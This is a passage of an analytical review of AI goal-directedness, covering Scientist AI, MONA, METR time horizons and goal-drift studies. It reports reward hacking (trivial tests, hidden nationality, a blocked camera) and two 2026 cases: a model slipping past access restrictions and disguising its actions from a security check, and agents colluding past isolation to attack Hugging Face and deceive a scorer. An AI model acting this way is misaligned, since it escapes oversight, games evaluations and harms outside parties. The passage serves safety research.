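The best action depends on the gardener's goal, which is not part of the predictions. A gardener who wants to save the tree should replace the soil, while one who wants to know the cause should kill the tree. Someone has to set the goal by deciding which of the last two columns to maximise.

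Bengio and colleagues would favour information in that choice. They propose a separate network that generates more informative experiments more often. If each experiment's probability were proportional to its information, the network would suggest cutting open the roots 64 per cent of the time, the fungicide 34 per cent and fresh soil 2 per cent. To train this network with fewer resources, they would first train another one on imaginary results to estimate how informative an experiment is. The system would produce each result by picking an experiment and a theory, then predicting what the experiment would show if the theory were true.

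Under the Scientist AI proposal, the AI would screen suggested experiments for harm, because the most informative experiment may be unethical. The proposal is also meant to exclude experiments that tamper with the source of the information. Both precautions are sensible, and they are needed because the experiment generator, like a planner, searches for actions that score well. The predictor may still have no goal, but the combined system has the goal of finding things out.

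This answers much of Gwern's second claim. A system can choose its own experiments even if the component that models the world has no goal concerning the results, and the criterion for choosing them can be kept in a separate part that people can read and change. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would learn as quickly as an agent that could act on its own suggestions immediately.

### How a predictor could regain agency

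Bengio and colleagues list ways a Scientist AI could become an agent by accident, in addition to the risk that a user will deliberately build a scaffold around it.

Bostrom worries that if an oracle's training rewarded accuracy over a long period, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. Training only on a fixed set of data avoids this. A subtler problem is that a forecast can affect what it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it does. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system makes. Route planners already influence the traffic they predict, because so many drivers follow them.

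One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but the answer may be wrong once someone publishes it. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system check whether releasing the forecast would do harm.

Training also doesn't determine a network's answer to a question with an impossible premise. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X can't happen, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits and none increases the training error. The proposed remedy is to reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable.

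The last possibility is that one of the theories itself contains a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because an agenda takes extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less likely from the start. Working out a secret plan would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. They say this threat needs more research.

### LawZero's safety argument

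LawZero, a nonprofit, continues this work. Its main technical result so far is a mathematical argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor disinterested if its training gives it no stake in what its predictions bring about. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never selects a predictor for the effects of using it. This requirement rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for future states of the world.

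The 2026 design allows agency outside the predictor. The surrounding software can search for actions and use tools, but the predictor estimates how much harm each action would do before the software takes it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer of software compares them with limits that people set in advance.

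The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. It compares the log odds of harm if the system answers with the log odds if it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent without an answer and 1 per cent with one, answering raises the odds about tenfold, an increase of 2.3 in natural log odds. If this exceeds the permitted increase, the system gives no prediction.

Most of the paper is about whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. A harmful plan would pass the check only if the predictor underestimated harm on many related questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all those with a given training error, and that training does not favour them. They prove that if they are right and some assumptions about training hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

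The proof depends on its premise about rarity. Suppose a harmful plan needs 50 separate underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance. If they are independent, the chance of all 50 occurring together is one in 10^50. But a neural network's errors usually aren't independent, because the same internal features contribute to many answers. If a single mistaken feature caused all 50 underestimates, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Supporting the premise therefore requires evidence about how errors cluster in real networks, as well as mathematics.

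Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They specify what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but have not completed an algorithm for it. They exclude misuse and harm from unintentional errors caused by too little data or computation. They also measure safety against the best prediction that the data allow, so a danger that the data don't reveal could go undetected. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the framework as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. That claim is premature because nobody has built the system at full scale. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing from Nvidia that it expects to be essential for training and testing the core components at scale.

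One of LawZero's experiments, described on its *Research* page, bears on whether a predictor might behave differently once training is over. The experimenters disturbed language models' activations while the models read a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. With examples, they could also learn to tell random noise from dropout, a technique that switches off some activations and that developers sometimes use only in training. This raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training. A predictor that used this information could give honest answers in training and different ones afterwards, though one would also have to explain why a disinterested predictor would do so.

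### Keeping foresight with the overseer

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) lets a system act but shortens the time horizon over which training optimizes its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to reward later. Under MONA, each action counts only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful it will be for the rest of the task. Leaving out any discount for delay, the two quantities are:

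$$\text{Ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, which the overseer must give without waiting to see how things turn out. This resembles the suggestion under Soares's post that people could rate an AI's work hour by hour.

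Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three environments built to tempt a system into reward hacking:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, and then a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass.
- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. Nationality determined the right answer every time, while cash flow indicated it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its choice of words. In one pair of applications that were identical apart from nationality, it described the same finances more critically for the English applicant than for the Welsh one.
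- **A camera and two boxes.** A simple program moved around a grid and earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, less 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The program learned to block the camera and push in both boxes.

In the camera game, if the honest route took 10 moves and the trick took 25, the honest route would earn 0.90 points and the trick 1.75. Ordinary training passes the extra points back to the move that blocks the camera, which strengthens that move. Under MONA, the move earns no immediate points and little approval, so training does not strengthen it.

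MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three environments. The coding model scored lower on its own tests but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests. The loan model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality hardly affected its results.

These results show that an overseer who has the foresight can supply it. In the camera game, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. MONA still worked when they added a lot of noise to the approval, but only with a horizon longer than one step, which also made hacking more likely. The two language-model tasks lasted only two steps each. None of the environments tested whether an overseer can judge the steps of a project too difficult for the overseer to plan.

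Approval also has to be independent of outcomes. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its writing, and the hacking returned. If an overseer played out every plan to the end and rewarded the result, the training would be ordinary reinforcement learning again.

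The main drawback is that a system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to get with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacks people can usually detect and fix.

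MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. It removes an incentive for long-term scheming but doesn't guarantee that the system won't scheme. A myopic agent may still have a world model, even though it doesn't need one to do well on one-step goals, and it may have learned long-term aims from its earlier training on text. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo's 2020 argument that a system with myopic training might nevertheless learn to optimise on its own.

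The follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is partly a replication. Using the original team's released data for the camera game, Heath confirmed that a neural network hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. He then replaced the ideal overseer with one that learned from examples which moves lead to good or bad behaviour. With the best learned overseer, the network still never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and mostly failed at the task.

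Heath trained that network for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the use of learned overseers. The absence of hacking is also less impressive, because a network that can hardly push one box into a hole is unlikely to discover a way of cheating that uses two boxes.

### Where each design puts the parts

| Design | Consequence model | Search for actions | Goal | Execution |
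|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | In the tool | In the tool | A parameter that people choose | People |
| Scientist AI answering questions | In the system | None | Whatever the person asking wants | People |
| Scientist AI choosing experiments | In the predictor | In the experiment generator | Information | People |
| Scientist AI checking an agent | In the predictor, and probably in the agent | In the agent | The agent's, within limits on harm | The agent, if the check allows it |
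| MONA | With the overseer, and perhaps in the agent | The agent chooses each step and the overseer judges where it leads | The overseer's approval | The agent |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | In the agent, if anywhere | Learned by the agent in training | Total reward | The agent |

The system in the second row is the only one that doesn't search for actions, and it can't decide anything until someone adds a criterion. Tool AI still searches for actions, so the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares see in plans themselves remains, however carefully people control the execution. Soares could still count a MONA agent and its overseer together as wanting their target. Unlike in ordinary training, the overseer holds the long-term part of that target and can change it.

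The designs also differ in how easily people could undo them. The economic pressure that Gwern describes falls on the slowest part of a system, which is often a person. A company that finds its reviewers too slow can turn a tool into an agent by adding code that carries out the top-ranked plan, and it can do much the same with a Scientist AI. Someone who wanted a MONA agent to pursue outcomes that its overseer can't foresee would have to retrain it.

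## What long-running AI systems show

Most of these designs exist only as proposals or small experiments. Meanwhile, companies have built agents that work on a task for hours or days. Their record can be used to check both Soares's 2023 claim that the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting and Turner's prediction that AI systems will carry out long tasks without goals that hold across situations.

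### How much longer the tasks have become

The usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks and record how often an AI system completes the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time.

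Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model around eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person takes. Suppose the curve gives a system an 80 per cent chance on tasks that take a person 12 minutes and a 50 per cent chance on tasks that take an hour. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the system should succeed 20 per cent of the time on tasks that take five hours.

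| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January, before a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

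METR added the Mythos figure to its chart in May 2026 and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Little data constrains the curve near the top of that range, so "at least 16 hours" is best read as a lower bound. METR also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as not robust.

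The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the system runs, and an AI may finish a 16-hour task much faster. It covers only software and research tasks, and METR acknowledges that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. A 16-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether a system could run a company, the sort of task Soares had in mind.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to AI systems becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes sounds a lot like re-aiming at a target, which Soares already counts as wanting. A useful check therefore needs to measure the pursuit of a goal separately from success in reaching it.

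### Effort and ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Under MEG, a system that tries hard but lacks skill gets a low score. Everitt and colleagues instead compare each model with what it could have achieved:

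$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the available blocks, which were each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. The researchers also tested its measuring separately, by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated which blocks it would choose for the tower if its errors were the same size as in that test.

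The two tallest of five blocks add up to 17.5 centimetres on average, and two random blocks add up to 15. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.3 centimetres, but the towers it builds average 16.6. It has achieved 1.6 of a possible 2.3 centimetres above chance, so its goal-directedness is about 0.7.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

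The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on different tasks, and mostly kept that order when the researchers measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. It was distinct from ability, however. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement of blocks almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

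These results are mild evidence against a tight link between how capable a model is and how strongly it pursues a goal. They are limited because stacking five blocks is a very short task by METR's standards. The researchers also had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions. Everitt and colleagues add that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. If so, a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing a different goal, brevity, and doing so effectively.

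*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tries to separate goal-directedness from ability by changing an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant goal-like cues affected its behaviour.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal over time. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions to pursue a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received messages that pushed against this goal, such as stakeholders' complaints about low profits, but nobody directly told it to change the goal.

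The researchers measured drift by how much less of its money an agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, would give a drift score of 0.2. When the instruction simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when the instruction added that profit was their one and only goal.

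In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while in order to cut emissions later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to buying low-emission shares even after 64 rounds of trading, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents were more likely to fail by keeping their old shares than by buying more of the same kind.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, agents increasingly replied with random strings too. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but they suggest that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

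An agent that keeps its high-emission shares out of habit is persistent but is not pursuing a goal, much as a well-practised rat goes on pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike. A long record of the same behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless someone has changed the circumstances and observed how the agent responds.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a clearer instruction, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Early results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

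Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself, rewriting an agent's original instruction to ask for low emissions after it had pursued profit for 15 rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The researchers can't tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit missed the change or ignored it. Since reasoning made such a difference, inattention seems a more likely cause than attachment to profit.

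For most of these models, then, the target was in the prompt, where Christiano's shop owner could change it.

Some preferences seem to come from training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming jobs in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. The code's comments contained arguments against the rule. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth job. It did not drift this way when the rule favoured security.

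The comments had much less effect in the other direction. A sensible programmer might also break a rule after reading a security warning, but that doesn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry over privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The experiment covers only three pairs of values in small codebases. An agent can also prefer secure code whenever the choice comes up without working towards any distant result.

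### Whether failures are consistent

A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal should fail in consistent ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running models at least 30 times on each question. They split the errors into bias, which is the error in a model's average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average.

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

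A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. The score approaches 1 as inconsistency accounts for more of the error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors were. This was true even among attempts at the same question, though longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest.

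The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, Soares's argument would lose some of its force. But the measure says less about goals than its name suggests, as the coding problems show. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, its expected error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore

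$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

A test the model passes nine times in ten contributes an incoherence of 0.9, and one it never passes contributes 0. High incoherence on these problems means the model fails tests it passes on other attempts. A system that aims to pass every test but sometimes fails would have high incoherence, and so might a system with no aim.

The link with reasoning length is also hard to interpret, because a model may reason for longer after it has started to go wrong. The results are evidence against the idea that most failures on long tasks come from a consistent hidden aim, but they can't exclude such an aim when a model fails the same way every time.

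### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying.

In one evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its work. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and told the user why.

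OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training to address this kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer. Some of the unwanted actions may therefore have happened because the model lost track of a restriction. That can't explain the second case, where the model's comments described the security check it was evading.

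A larger incident took place in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the test. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that the investigators call "highly-persistent".

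Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out the codes by other means. They could have submitted the codes for a perfect score, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject the codes. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive one.

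Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs in the test.

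Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. For example, one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

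Some agents also risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the other agents. Others pressured them to do this, arguing that those agents had already spoiled their own chances.

The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and did not check the classification of motives in detail, so the broad pattern is better supported than the exact counts.

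### What the agents were pursuing

The simplest explanation, that the agents pursued their assigned tasks too hard, fits the public submission fairly well, since the model had conflicting instructions and carried out one of them. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, although a commenter suggested something similar on a Planned Obsolescence blog post in which one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. The instructions in that incident allowed the agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length and tried to look as if they had followed it.

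Pursuit of a passing score explains more of the agents' behaviour, including why they kept working on tasks they had judged impossible. Reinforcement learning on tasks like these rewards a system for passing, so it could strengthen whatever leads to a pass, including attempts to deceive a scorer. This is close to Christiano's suggestion that such systems may come to pursue reward or something that consistently accompanies it.

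It doesn't explain as easily why agents gave up their own chances to help others. Some believed they had little left to lose, but at least one had a large remaining budget. According to one researcher, training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so helping may be another behaviour that training rewarded. Nobody has established this, because the investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

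There is much less evidence of a goal that persists across situations. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked in the same direction for days, but they all had the same kind of task and expected the same kind of scoring. In the fund experiments, most of the newer models changed their target when the researchers changed the instruction. So far, the evidence fits Turner's prediction better than the picture of a system that defends one goal against everybody.

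The evidence doesn't rule out stable goals, however, because Arike et al. and Everitt et al. tested only goals they had put in the prompt. Arike et al. also cite an earlier study in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Coding agents' preference for security is another possible example, though a much milder one.

A system can also be dangerous without a stable goal. The agents attacked a real company while pursuing a goal that may have lasted only as long as one test.

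### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Task length and persistence have grown together, as Soares expected, but developers train for both. If a system earns reward only by finishing a long task, training strengthens its persistence along with the skills the task needs. Skill and persistence would then appear together even if a system could have learned the skills without trying so hard to get past restrictions.

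Longer runs also provide more opportunities for something to go wrong. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one is about 1 per cent over 10 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. The system would therefore cause many more incidents on long tasks even if it were no more determined than on short ones.

OpenAI says its earlier models were less persistent and failed to find a way past the restrictions. A model may give up because it has little tendency to continue or because it lacks the ability to think of anything else to try. Everitt and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations if researchers applied it to much longer tasks.

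A better comparison would train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, using the same amount of computation. The first copy would earn reward only for finishing, while the second would earn as much for stopping and reporting the problem as for finishing when a task was impossible or required permission it didn't have. Researchers would measure both copies' time horizons on tasks the copies could complete within the rules, and see what each did when someone withdrew permission or changed the goal halfway through.

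If the second copy could do equally long tasks and still stopped when it should, long-horizon ability would not require resisting people's restrictions. If its time horizon shrank whenever training made it more willing to stop, Soares's argument would gain support. Both copies would still work around ordinary obstacles such as software bugs, so both would want things in his behaviourist sense. The experiment would test whether systems that want things in this sense also resist people as a result.

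OpenAI took a step in this direction when it retrained its long-running model, but it added new monitoring at the same time and gave no figures for how the retraining affected the length of tasks the model could do.

Researchers could test what an agent is pursuing much as Adams and Dickinson tested their rats. They could give agents identical impossible tasks, tell some that the score no longer counts, and see which keep trying to deceive the scorer. Agents that stopped would have been pursuing the score while it counted, whereas those that continued would be acting either from habit or for another goal. Further changes to the task could help distinguish between those two explanations.
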